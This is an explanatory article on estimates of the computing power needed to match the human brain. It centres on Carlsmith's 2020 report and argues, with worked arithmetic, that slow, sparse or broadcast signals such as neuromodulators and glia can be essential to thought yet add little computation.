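# Why slow brain signals can be essential to thought yet cheap to compute

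## What is being counted, and which brain signals are slow?

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, and since at least the 1950s people have tried to work out how powerful a computer would have to be to match it. A brain-compute estimate is the number of arithmetic operations per second that would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Some forecasts of advanced AI start from such an estimate. Most estimates come from counting one kind of event, the arrival of a fast electrical signal at a connection between two neurons. Brains also depend on chemical signals that act over seconds or minutes, and on signals from cells that are not neurons. The estimates add few or no operations for these, on the argument that a signal that is slow, rare or sent to many cells at once takes few operations to model, however much depends on it.

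The fullest attempt is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people do. His figures are still used as a reference. For example, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his preferred value of 1e15 (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) operations per second.

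The operations are floating point operations (FLOPs). Each is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits with an exponent. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. For scale, a V100, a data-centre chip that sold for around $10,000 when Carlsmith wrote, performs up to about 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performs about 4e17. FLOP/s doesn't measure memory or the traffic of numbers between chips. Carlsmith deliberately assumes adequate amounts of both, so a computer that reaches his FLOP/s figure might still fail in practice. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) names memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power.

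### Enough to do the task

Carlsmith defines a task as a required relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour, and reviewing a randomly chosen *Nature* paper within a week, as well as an average peer reviewer would. A given number of FLOP/s is enough if a machine could use it to perform every such task that a human brain can. It doesn't matter how the machine gets from input to output or whether it is conscious.

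He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge over a river when you know of only one existing bridge there. If that bridge is brick, counting its bricks gives a number that is enough for the new one, though a better design might need fewer. If it is steel, asking how many bricks it is equivalent to means little until someone specifies what the new bridge has to do. A brain-compute estimate likewise gives a number that is enough, but not necessarily the smallest. The number is also uncertain, because brains do not run on FLOPs and someone has to do the conversion.

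Copying the brain is a different project and requires a different amount of computation. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which reproduces its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of description. The computation required depends almost entirely on that level. Carlsmith reports that their estimates range from 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations to 1e43 FLOP/s for a model that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules. Nobody knows which level a faithful copy would need, and Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) among the features whose functional importance neuroscientists still understand poorly.

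A task estimate has less to account for. Carlsmith's main method considers the brain's mechanisms only as far as they change the signals that one cell sends to others. If a short formula has the same effect on those signals as a thousand chemical reactions, he counts only the computation the formula needs.

### Spikes, synapses and the baseline

A neuron pumps ions across its membrane, which maintains a voltage of around −70 millivolts at rest. If inputs raise the voltage to about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This jump is called a spike. It travels down the axon, the neuron's long output fibre, to the points where the axon's branches meet other cells. Most of these meeting points are chemical synapses, where a gap of about 20 nanometres separates the two cells. The spike lets calcium into the sending side, and the calcium can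 trigger the release of neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap, binds to receptors on the receiving neuron and raises or lowers that neuron's voltage. Release is partly random, and its probability varies widely between synapses. The synaptic weight is the expected size of the voltage change, and a "spike through synapse" is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

Carlsmith's baseline is a multiplication:

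- 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second
- 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs each = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

Neurons fire less often on average than many earlier estimates assumed; several used figures near 100 spikes per second. In estimating the rate, Carlsmith gives most weight to evidence from the brain's energy use. Lennie calculated in 2003, from the energy each spike uses, that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes per second, and that a sustained average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings tend to give higher rates, but electrodes pick up the most active cells and miss many that rarely fire.

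One FLOP per event covers the simplest model, in which the computer adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The upper figure of 100 allows for a more elaborate model. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, counts 40 FLOPs for modeling how the current at a synapse rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith also allows up to 100 FLOPs per event for learning, and between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for computing whether each neuron fires. That again comes to 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s over 1e11 neurons. The three items add up to 3e13 to 3e17, but he doesn't report that total because the ranges are too rough to justify the precision.

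The baseline range is very wide. Half of its width on a logarithmic scale comes from the choice between 1 and 100 FLOPs per event, which is a judgement about how elaborate a model needs to be. A slow mechanism that needed 1e13 FLOP/s would double the bottom of the range but add only a hundredth of a percent to the top. The baseline also counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond, at one FLOP per update, would need 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s for those updates alone.

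### Four kinds of slow signal

Published estimates differ on whether slower signals need compute beyond this. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a reference value of 1e16 FLOP/s, within a range of 1e15 to 1e17. It attributes the rise from the bottom of that range partly to computation in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, and partly to "slower neuromodulatory and glial dynamics". Carlsmith's best guess is that the slower signals add nothing substantial. A "slow signal" is anything whose effects take from about a tenth of a second to hours. Most of the discussion concerns four pieces of biology.

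**Neuromodulators** are chemicals, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, that neurons can release away from any synapse. Their main effect is often to change how groups of neurons respond to other inputs. They alter the firing properties of neurons and the effective strength of synapses, so the same circuit can produce quite different patterns of activity when the modulators change.

**Neuropeptides** are small protein-like messengers, and the brain uses more than a hundred kinds. Neurons release them sparingly. Leng and Ludwig, in a 2008 review that Carlsmith draws on, estimate that a neuron fires several hundred spikes for each packet it releases. Once released, a peptide can last for minutes and reach targets hundreds of micrometres away, at least ten thousand times the width of a synaptic gap. Zanichelli and colleagues link the long duration to the lack of a specific mechanism for clearing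 peptides away.

**Metabotropic receptors** respond to a transmitter by starting a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell, which then open channels or change other proteins. A fast receptor, by contrast, is itself an ion channel, which opens when a transmitter binds to it and closes within a small fraction of a second. Nearly all neuropeptides act through metabotropic receptors, as do some ordinary transmitters. Glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, acts on both types, so the same molecule can carry a fast signal and a slow one.

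**Astrocytes** are star-shaped glial cells whose thin branches wrap around blood vessels and synapses. One human astrocyte may touch around two million synapses. Astrocytes have receptors for many transmitters. When these receptors are active, calcium rises inside the cell, which can lead the astrocyte to release transmitters of its own. Astrocytes do not fire spikes as neurons do. Improved counts put the ratio of glia to neurons near one to one, rather than the ten to one long given in textbooks, and astrocytes make up perhaps 20 to 40 percent of the glia.

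The table compares typical times for these processes with the millisecond that a spike lasts. The times come from the neuroscience literature that Carlsmith surveys, except the hours in the last row, which are a textbook figure.

| Process | What the time measures | Typical time | Multiple of one spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | Length of the voltage jump | About 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Fast receptor at a synapse | Length of the effect on the next neuron | About 20 milliseconds | 20 |
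| Short-term change in synaptic strength | How long the change lasts | Hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds | Hundreds to thousands |
| Metabotropic receptor | How long the effect lasts | Hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes | 1e2 to 1e6 |
| Calcium rise across a whole astrocyte | Length of the response | Seconds to tens of seconds | 1e3 to 1e4 |
| Neuropeptide between cells | How long it persists | Minutes | About 1e5 |
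| Gene expression after neural activity | Time until genes respond | Minutes for the first genes, hours for later ones | 1e5 to 1e7 |

These are typical values, and some signals in the slow rows can be much faster. Fine branches of astrocytes can respond about 120 milliseconds after nearby neurons do, and *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports dopamine release in mice that follows individual movements.

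The second column is needed because "slow" can mean several things. Carlsmith distinguishes the time it takes to trigger a signal, the time the signal spends in transit, the delay before it has an effect, the interval between signals, and the time the effect lasts. A signal can be slow in one of these ways and not in others. An effect that lasts ten minutes might follow from one release or from hundreds, and a modeller counting operations needs to know how many releases there were.

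Tying a shoelace is over before any gene has responded to it, and Carlsmith accepts that a model of such a quick task could leave out the slowest machinery. But brains also learn to tie shoelaces, and an estimate of the computation needed for everything a brain can do has to include changes that build up over days and years. Zanichelli and colleagues put the full span of the brain's timescales at twelve orders of magnitude or more, from milliseconds for electrical activity to decades for physical change.

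### Two senses of "important"

When a neuroscientist calls a signal important, the evidence is usually that something fails without it. An engineer estimating the total computation needs to know what share of the operations the signal would take up. Carlsmith (2020) separates these questions in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, the shorter summary of his findings. He grants that some of the slower mechanisms matter, and asks only whether they meaningfully increase an estimate that already covers standard neuron signaling and learning.

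A process can be essential to thought yet add little to an estimate of the brain's computation. Thought stops within seconds if the blood supply is cut off, but hardly anyone includes FLOP/s for blood flow, because most experts doubt that it plays a direct part in processing information. An estimate can also include signals that aren't essential. Groups of neurons often seem to represent the same quantity redundantly, so a count of spikes may include many that a brain could lose without much harm.

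Parkinson's disease is the standard example of losing a signal that certainly carries information. Patients lose dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, a small region of the midbrain that supplies dopamine to the striatum, a deep structure central to movement. Their movement becomes slow and stiff. Judged by the effects of losing it, dopamine is among the brain's most important signals. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* recounts that pathologists noticed the missing dopamine early, which led to treatment with L-DOPA. The body converts L-DOPA into dopamine, and the drug remains a mainstay for the motor symptoms.

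These neurons still produce only a tiny fraction of the brain's spikes. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* gives their steady firing rate as 4 to 5 spikes per second. A million of them, a generous figure for the human midbrain, would produce about 5e6 spikes per second, while 1e11 neurons at Carlsmith's rates produce 1e10 to 1e11. The dopamine neurons would therefore account for between one spike in 2,000 and one in 20,000.

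L-DOPA also suggests that part of what dopamine does for movement depends on its general level, which a model could represent with very few numbers. A tablet raises the supply of dopamine for hours and cannot reproduce the timing of any particular burst, yet many patients move much better. This evidence is weak because surviving dopamine neurons take up some of the drug and may restore some of the timing, and because the treatment does not work equally well for every symptom.

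Counting spikes at the source also leaves out the computation needed to model their effects at the receiving end. Dopamine reaches a very large number of synapses. If thousands of neurons can share one number for the local dopamine level, modeling its effects adds almost no computation to the baseline. If every synapse needs its own running record of what the dopamine should change, the model has to keep 1e14 or more records, and the amount of computation depends on how often it must update them.

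## How can a signal be essential yet cheap to compute?

The computation that a signal requires depends on how many numbers a model keeps for it, how often the model updates each one, and how many operations an update takes:

FLOP/s = number of state variables × updates per second × FLOPs per update

A state variable is a number that a model stores and updates to represent part of the brain, such as the voltage of one neuron or the dopamine level in one region. Carlsmith's synapse budget treats synapses as the variables and arriving spikes as the updates. A compute estimate of this form doesn't include how much depends on the signal, so a variable that the model can't do without may still take only a few operations to run.

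The low-cost argument applies the formula to slow signals:

1. The FLOP/s that a signal adds is the product of these three quantities.
2. A slow signal requires few updates per second. A sparse signal, one that occurs rarely, causes few events. A broadcast signal, one message that reaches many cells, requires few variables.
3. Most neuromodulation and most glial signaling is slow, sparse or broadcast.
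4. Each update takes a modest number of FLOPs.
5. So these signals add little to a baseline that already covers spikes, synapses and learning.

The formula is bookkeeping and hard to dispute. Whether neuromodulation and glial signaling have these properties is a biological question. Being slow, rare or broadcast doesn't reduce the FLOPs needed for each update, so the claim that updates take few FLOPs needs separate evidence.

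### Slow signals need fewer updates

Suppose the dopamine level in some region moves towards a new value with a time constant of one second, so it closes about 63% of the gap in a second. In 10 milliseconds it closes about 1%. A model that updates the level every 10 milliseconds and holds it steady in between is never wrong by more than about 1% of the gap, and it makes 100 updates per second. For a process with a time constant of one millisecond, the same accuracy takes an update every 10 microseconds, or 100,000 per second, which is a thousand times as many.

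The sampling theorem, a standard result in signal processing, states that if a signal contains no frequency above f cycles per second, slightly more than 2f evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct it exactly. Just over two samples per second would capture a level that never fluctuates faster than once a second. In practice, modellers update more often than this theoretical minimum, because the reconstruction uses samples from both before and after each moment, and a running model has only the past ones. A hundred updates per second is ample for a signal that changes over seconds.

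How often a model must update a signal depends on how fast its value changes, not how long the signal lasts. A burst of dopamine could raise the local level within a tenth of a second and leave it high for many seconds. The model then has to update quickly to capture the rise but can update less often during the decline.

The model also has to add up the fast events that feed a slowly changing level. For dopamine, one addition per spike of the neurons that release it takes about 5e6 FLOP/s, less than a millionth of the baseline's low end. Working out when those neurons fire adds no compute, because the baseline already covers every neuron's firing.

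### Sparse signals cause fewer events

A rare event can have fast and complicated effects and still take little compute to model, because the model computes those effects only when the event happens. The growth and loss of synapses is the extreme case. Carlsmith cites a 2005 study of adult mice that lost and regrew 3 to 5 percent of their dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry many synapses, over two weeks. If a human brain lost 4 percent of its 1e15 synapses every two weeks and grew as many, it would make about 6e7 such changes per second. At 100,000 FLOPs per change, the total would be 6e12 FLOP/s, below the low end of the baseline.

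That result depends heavily on the turnover rate. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith's project that networks of neurons can rewire themselves over tens of minutes. If that meant a 4 percent turnover every half hour, there would be about 4e10 changes per second. At the same 100,000 FLOPs each, they would require 4e15 FLOP/s.

Neuropeptides are a more typical case. Leng and Ludwig estimate that an oxytocin neuron releases about one packet every few seconds. If all 1e11 neurons released a packet every three seconds, a model would have to handle about 3e10 releases per second. At 100 FLOPs each, that is 3e12 FLOP/s. This is probably an overestimate, because oxytocin neurons specialise in secretion.

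A model can skip the time between events only if it can calculate afterwards what happened in the gap. For simple decay, it computes how much of the old value remains when the next event arrives, which takes perhaps ten FLOPs whether the gap lasted a millisecond or an hour. If several variables affect one another during the gap, the model may have to simulate the gap step by step. A large cortical simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues in 2009 used both approaches, updating every neuron at each time step but each synapse only when a spike arrived.

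### Broadcast signals need fewer variables

The basic reason is that a global signal takes fewer bits to specify, almost by definition, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador*, a summary of a 2019 interview. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter makes a similar point about ephaptic effects, in which the electric fields around active neurons influence their neighbours. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, he expects these effects to add negligible computation because one number would cover thousands of synapses.

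A neuron has roughly a few thousand synapses, so a model with one number for every few thousand synapses would keep about as many numbers as there are neurons. If each number covered a cubic millimetre of tissue, which contains tens of thousands of neurons, the model would need far fewer. A signal that covers the whole brain needs only one.

The table gives four worked examples. A gain is a number that scales how strongly a neuron responds to its inputs. The last column compares each result with 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's preferred value for the whole brain.

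| Case | State variables | Updates per second | FLOPs per update | FLOP/s | Share of 1e15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 modulator levels for the whole brain | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1e5 | One ten-billionth |
| 100 modulator levels in each cubic millimetre | 1e8 | 100 | 10 | 1e11 | 0.01% |
| A peptide release from every neuron every 3 seconds | 1e11 | 0.3 | 100 | 3e12 | 0.3% |
| A gain for every neuron | 1e11 | 10 | 10 | 1e13 | 1% |

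Ten FLOPs per update is a reasonable allowance, because nine additions and multiplications are enough to apply decay to the dopamine in one cube, add what neurons have just released, and mix it with the six neighbouring cubes.

The brain-wide levels would take little compute even if that allowance were far too low. Each update could take a billion FLOPs before the total reached 1e13. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to reproduce a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and Carlsmith estimates that running it takes about 1e7 FLOPs per simulated millisecond. A billion FLOPs would therefore run that network for about 100 simulated milliseconds.

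There is much less margin with a gain for every neuron, which takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron. In total, that is 1% of Carlsmith's preferred value but equal to his lowest estimate for spikes through synapses. Whether the gain adds much computation depends on how the rest of the model treats a neuron. The simplest firing rule he considers keeps positive totals and sets negative ones to zero, 100 times a second. This also takes 100 FLOP/s, so the gain would take as much computation as deciding whether to fire. A popular model by Eugene Izhikevich uses two equations and takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, so a gain would add less than 1%. In the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents the ion channels explicitly, it would add about 0.01%.

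### Computing a signal and applying it

These figures cover only the computation needed to update the signal's value. The model must also change whatever the signal acts on, which can take much more computation.

Suppose that noradrenaline makes every synapse in the brain 20% more effective. One number, 1.2, describes the signal completely. Updating it 100 times a second at 10 FLOPs per update takes 1,000 FLOP/s. But the simplest model uses only one FLOP, an addition, for each spike through a synapse. If the model must first multiply the synaptic weight by 1.2, each event takes two FLOPs. At the low end of the baseline, this doubles the compute for synapses by adding 1e13 FLOP/s, so applying the signal takes ten billion times as much compute as updating it.

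The simplest model needs only one FLOP per event because a spike either arrives or doesn't. As Carlsmith explains, the weight is only multiplied by 0 or 1, and a program can skip that step. With a gain of 1.2, the program has to do the multiplication. The extra FLOP hardly matters in a budget of 100 FLOPs per event, so this problem is serious only for people who believe the low estimates. The extra multiplication is also why Zador's reason isn't enough by itself, because a signal that takes few bits to specify can take many operations to apply.

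A modeller can usually avoid multiplying every weight by 1.2, because adding up the weights and multiplying the total gives the same result. Doing this at every time step may save few multiplications, though, since neurons receive few spikes. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving a spike every ten seconds, gets 100 spikes per second. A model with 10-millisecond steps would multiply the total 100 times a second, which is as many multiplications as scaling the weight for each spike.

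It is better to change the neuron's threshold. Making every input 1.2 times as strong has the same effect on when the neuron fires as lowering its threshold from 15 to 12.5 millivolts above rest. The model does one division to find the new threshold and one multiplication to rescale the voltage that has already built up, without changing the synapses. Ten changes of gain per second take 20 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2e12 FLOP/s for the brain. The two operations per change are well within the table's ten FLOPs per update.

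The threshold trick is exact only if the voltage responds in proportion to the input. Izhikevich's model contains the square of the voltage, so a modeller would have to multiply the total input once per time step instead, which adds one FLOP to the model's 13.

When a modulator strengthens some inputs to a neuron and weakens others, the model needs a separate total for each group of inputs, and it saves less computation as the number of groups grows. But once the model has the gain at each synapse, it needs at most one extra multiplication per spike through a synapse, or 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s in all.

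Signals that control learning are harder to simplify because they change each synapse differently. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large-scale brain simulations at the University of Waterloo, often uses a rule that multiplies the activity of the sending neuron, the activity of the receiving neuron and an error signal, which in the brain might be dopamine. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* gives a figure of three to five operations per synapse for each update, so the total depends on how often updates run. If the model updates a synapse only when a spike arrives there, the rule takes 3e13 to 5e15 FLOP/s, which is three to five times the lowest estimate for transmitting the same spikes. This fits within Carlsmith's range because he already allows up to 100 FLOPs per event for learning.

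### A thermostat and a learning rate

A thermostat can control a lot with very little computation. In a cold winter, a house without a working thermostat may be unpleasant to live in, yet the thermostat only compares the room temperature with a set value, perhaps once a minute. Temperature changes slowly, so checking a thousand times a second would achieve nothing, and one reading can serve the whole house. The comparison fails for a computer model of the brain. Warm air spreads through a house by itself, as dopamine does in a real brain, where receptors respond to it without any calculation. The computer has to calculate those responses, and cells with different receptors respond differently to the same dopamine.

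The learning rate used to train an artificial neural network is a closer match, since it involves computation at the receiving end too. Training adjusts the network's weights many times in small steps, and the learning rate scales every adjustment. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the network barely improves. Engineers usually vary it gradually over thousands of steps with a formula that takes a handful of FLOPs.

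Applying the learning rate takes one multiplication per weight at each training step. This adds little computation because the program first runs the network forwards and backwards on a batch of examples. With 1,000 examples in the batch, each weight has already taken part in thousands of operations. In the simplest brain model, a synapse performs only one operation per spike, so a single extra multiplication is large by comparison. The learning rate also affects only the changes in weights, whereas neuromodulators can alter what a circuit is doing at the moment. Many training programs also keep two running averages for every weight, which are more like a signal that leaves its own record at each synapse.

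### A rule of thumb and its conditions

Carlsmith infers that slow or imprecise signals take little compute, but only as a heuristic that holds "other things equal". His reasons differ slightly from the formula. He thinks it is harder to do a lot of complex, useful processing with slow parts, as a computer built from slow parts is less powerful. He also thinks cells that can send individual messages are better equipped for complex processing than cells that can only signal to a whole group.

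Those claims are about what the brain can do with a signal, while the formula measures how much compute a modeller needs to reproduce it. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does. Ephaptic effects raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Pearlmutter would represent them with very few numbers, but Carlsmith notes that modeling the electric fields themselves could take a lot of FLOP/s. The argument that slow signals take little compute therefore assumes that a rough summary of the physics is good enough for the task. The formula can't establish that, so someone has to build the simplified model and see whether it works.

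Carlsmith accepts that these inferences aren't conclusive. A slow signal could result from more complicated decisions than a fast one, or have more complicated effects. The argument is best treated as a default that evidence about a particular signal can overturn.

If a signal has the same value everywhere in the brain, that alone is almost enough to ensure that computing it takes little compute. A hundred such signals would take only 1e9 FLOP/s, even with a million updates per second. Slowness is a much weaker guarantee, because it might lower the update rate a thousandfold, while the number of variables can be anything from one to more than 1e15.

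For a slow signal to be cheap, several things have to be true at once:

- The number of separate values has to stay far below the number of synapses, at the receiving end as well as at the source. A single release of dopamine that leaves a different trace at every synapse doesn't meet this condition.
- The steps that lead up to the slow change also have to be slow or rare. Carlsmith points out that a change can occur infrequently even though the variables that determine it require frequent updates.
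- The model has to be able to hold the slow variables steady while the fast ones move on. Eve Marder, who studies the circuits that produce rhythms in the crustacean stomach, told Carlsmith's project that fast and slow processes interact, and that the customary division between them comes partly from the limits of experiments and computer models.
- Each update has to take a modest number of FLOPs. With one variable per neuron and ten updates per second, 1,000 FLOPs per update would already reach 1e15 FLOP/s.
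- Applying the signal has to fit into work that the baseline already covers, as it does when a gain becomes a change of threshold.
- There can't be too many signals of this kind, since their costs add up. Adam Marblestone, a technical advisor on Carlsmith's report, thought it hard to rule out that processes such as neuropeptide signaling are slow but so numerous that they still matter to the total.

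## How have estimates of brain compute used this argument?

Many published estimates leave out slow signals without giving a reason. Carlsmith reviews nine, from 1989 to 2017, that count one unit of computation for each spike through a synapse, much as his baseline does. They range from about 1e12 to 1e17 units per second, mostly because they use different figures for synapses and firing rates. The formula has no term for neuromodulators or glial cells. In the latest of the nine, from 2017, the physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 1e11 neurons by 1e4 connections and one spike per second to get 1e15. He added that there were many poorly understood complications.

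In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard included the brain's chemistry by counting its proteins as processors, and arrived at 1e21 calculations per second, 10,000 times the top of that range. Anyone who leaves the chemistry out therefore needs a reason to think that most of it adds little to the total.

### Storage and computation in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom had to face the question because they wanted to copy a brain, which is more demanding than matching its performance. Their 2008 roadmap grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop and has a chapter on the complications, beyond spikes and synapses, that a copy might have to include.

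They call modelling all the interactions of neuromodulators "probably crucial", because neuromodulation affects mood, consciousness, learning and perception. They put the number of known neuromodulators at more than 200, and expected researchers to find around 50 more transmitters from receptors that had no known chemical partner at the time. They describe measuring each interaction and turning it into a quantitative model as a sizeable challenge for neuroscience, but don't treat it as a problem of computing power.

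Sandberg and Bostrom use the argument from speed when they discuss the body. Blood carries hormones, nutrients, salts and dissolved gases to the brain, and a copied brain would need a substitute. They count 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which take seconds or longer to change, and conclude that a model of them would be relatively simple compared with the rest of the emulation. The arithmetic supports this, since updating 2,500 levels 100 times a second at 10 FLOPs per update takes 2.5e6 FLOP/s, and even a million updates a second would take only 2.5e10 FLOP/s. They add that a model that had to follow the interactions between proteins would be more complex, because the human body may have about 650,000 kinds of these interactions.

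Chemicals released inside the brain are harder to model because their levels differ from place to place. Nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, can spread 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres from the cell that releases it. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which dopamine from a single release is detectable up to 20 micrometres away and has a half-life of 100 milliseconds. They would model a fast-spreading gas on a coarse grid, but warn that a substance that does not diffuse easily needs a grid almost as fine as the neurons.

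They don't work out how much compute the finer grid would take, but it is easy to estimate. A brain of a million cubic millimetres contains 1e9 cubes with sides of 0.1 millimetres, or about 1.25e11 cubes with sides of 20 micrometres, which is more than one per neuron. At 100 updates per second and 10 FLOPs per update, a single modulator takes 1e12 FLOP/s on the coarse grid and about 1.25e14 on the fine one. The fine-grid figure is more than ten times the low end of Carlsmith's baseline. A short reach can therefore undo much of the reduction in compute that comes from broadcasting, unless a coarser grid is good enough.

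Sandberg and Bostrom describe waves of calcium that spread through networks of glial cells and excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Neuromodulators in turn affect the calcium. If this processing is significant and fine-grained, they write, an emulation would have to model glia in the same way as neurons, and its storage needs would rise at least tenfold. But glial calcium generally changes over seconds or more, so the model could use longer time steps, and the computation would rise "far less steeply". They don't explain the tenfold figure, but it matches the old textbook ratio of glia to neurons, which later counts corrected.

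How much the glial variables add to the computation depends on how often the model updates them relative to the neuronal ones. Suppose a model keeps ten glial variables for every neuronal one, and each update takes the same number of FLOPs. Updating the glial variables a thousandth as often adds 1% to the computation. Updating neurons every millisecond and glia every 10 milliseconds doubles it. Sandberg and Bostrom's reasoning holds in both cases, since a doubling is still far below a tenfold rise, but the added computation isn't always negligible.

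They summarise the complications with informal ratings:

| Feature | How likely an emulation is to need it | Difficulty of including it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synaptic strength | Very likely | Minor: one to three more variables per synapse |
| Neuromodulators not yet discovered | Very likely | Minor: similar to the known ones |
| Chemicals that spread between cells | Somewhat likely | Medium: needs diffusion models and fine geometry |
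| Body chemistry | Somewhat likely | Medium: needs data on the body's compounds |
| New neurons and rewiring | Somewhat likely | Medium: needs models of how cells grow |
| Glia | Possible | Minor: more compartments, probably on a slower timescale |

The right-hand column rates how hard each feature is to build, not how much computation it takes. Simulating new neurons, for example, requires elaborate models of cell growth but appears to take little computation compared with simulating neural activity. Sandberg and Bostrom add that an emulation meant to work for only a few days could probably omit new neurons. An estimate covering years of learning can't omit them.

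The workshop's participants were less sure that chemistry could be simplified. In an informal poll, they appeared to agree that an emulation would need a level of detail between a network of spiking neurons and a model of the cell's metabolism. By the roadmap's rough figures, the metabolic model takes ten million times as much computation as the spiking network.

### Glia and the energy argument

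*Glial Signaling* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, covers only glia. Based on speed, numbers and energy, it concludes that glia may increase the brain's capacity for signaling by a small factor but probably don't change the nature or extent of that signaling.

To estimate speed, AI Impacts checks Sandberg and Bostrom's remark about slow calcium against an experiment. In 1998, Newman and Zahs touched glial cells in a rat's retina and saw a wave of calcium spread outwards at about 14 micrometres per second. The largest waves grew to about 400 micrometres across, which took around 14 seconds. AI Impacts estimates that this speed is about a million times slower than a spike's.

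The experiment is good evidence that glia can't send messages quickly over long distances, but weaker evidence about how many updates a model needs, because faster local events could be happening at many places along a slow wave's path. AI Impacts acknowledges that further study might reveal faster signaling or show that estimates based on timescale are too low.

AI Impacts relies on a count by Azevedo and colleagues that supports a one-to-one ratio of glia to neurons. It could find no research behind the popular claim that glia outnumber neurons by five or ten to one. Some glia can fire spikes like neurons, but they make up only an estimated 5 to 10 percent of cells, too few to change an estimate of brain compute much.

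AI Impacts added an energy argument to Sandberg and Bostrom's case. The brain uses a lot of energy, about two thirds of which helps neurons send signals. If glia could do as much computation as neurons for much less energy, evolution would have had a reason to fill the brain with glia, but they don't take up most of it. AI Impacts also argues that it would be surprising if two kinds of computing element in the same brain had radically different efficiency. It calls this mild evidence, and the argument works only if energy use tracks computation.

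AI Impacts concludes only that glia are unlikely to do substantially more computation than neurons. Glia could still do as much as neurons, which would double an estimate based on neurons alone. Doubling is a small change to a baseline range that spans a factor of 10,000.

### Carlsmith's four criteria

Carlsmith covers more mechanisms. He credits Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to the project and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, with emphasising the difference between whether a mechanism matters and whether it enlarges the budget. He then compares each mechanism with standard neuron signaling on four criteria:

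- **Speed** covers how long a signal takes to trigger, to arrive and to have an effect.
- **Spatial precision** is whether a signal goes to one cell or to a whole group.
- **Number or frequency** covers how common the mechanism is and how often it operates. Carlsmith considers rarity a fairly straightforward reason to budget fewer FLOP/s, though no guarantee.
- **Task relevance** is the evidence that the mechanism contributes to what a living brain does. An effect that researchers can produce in a dish may not occur in an animal, or may not matter there.

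A signal's speed, precision and frequency affect how many operations it takes to model, while its task relevance affects whether a model needs it at all. Carlsmith doesn't assume that a signal has a role just because experiments can't yet rule one out. Someone who assumes that biological detail matters until shown otherwise would reach higher estimates from the same evidence.

The table condenses his assessments.

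| Mechanism | Speed | Spatial precision | Number or frequency | Evidence of task relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators, peptides and other chemical signals | Slow | Low | Very common, though some releases are rare | Strong |
| Glia | Some responses in about 0.1 seconds, others in seconds or longer | Can be high | About one cell per neuron | Moderate |
| Electrical synapses | Very fast | High | Probably fewer than chemical synapses | Some, but probably a lesser role |
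| Electric fields around neurons | Uncertain | Low | Unknown | Weak |
| Unusual signaling along axons | Mixed | High | Unclear | Mostly from work in dishes |
| Blood flow | Hundreds of milliseconds | Low | Unknown | Weak |

Chemical signals have the strongest evidence of relevance. Carlsmith quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch's example of stealthy footsteps at night, which can make the heart pound and put all the senses on alert. Neuromodulators help cause this brain-wide change of state. Carlsmith also cites a 2019 study by Smith and colleagues that found gene-activity evidence for dozens of separate peptide networks connecting the neurons of the cortex.

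He discounts them because most are slow and many act on groups of cells. Leng and Ludwig, whose review he cites for the rarity of peptide release, describe peptides as "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another. Peptides take more of a neuron's resources to send because the cell can't take them back up and reuse them, as it does with ordinary transmitters. This may be part of the reason they are rarely released. Neuromodulators also help control changes at synapses, so his allowance for learning may already cover some of what they do. He calls this a coarse picture of a very diverse set of signals, some of which may not be slow, imprecise or rare.

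The case for discounting glia can't rely on the same grounds. Carlsmith reports that astrocytes can detect the activity of a single synapse, and that their calcium signals can stay within a small part of the cell, contrary to what researchers had assumed. He therefore relies more on cell counts and energy use. He reasons that if an average glial cell took as many FLOP/s as an average neuron, glia would probably less than double the total. This comparison could fail, he adds, because an astrocyte may have more connections to other cells than a neuron does.

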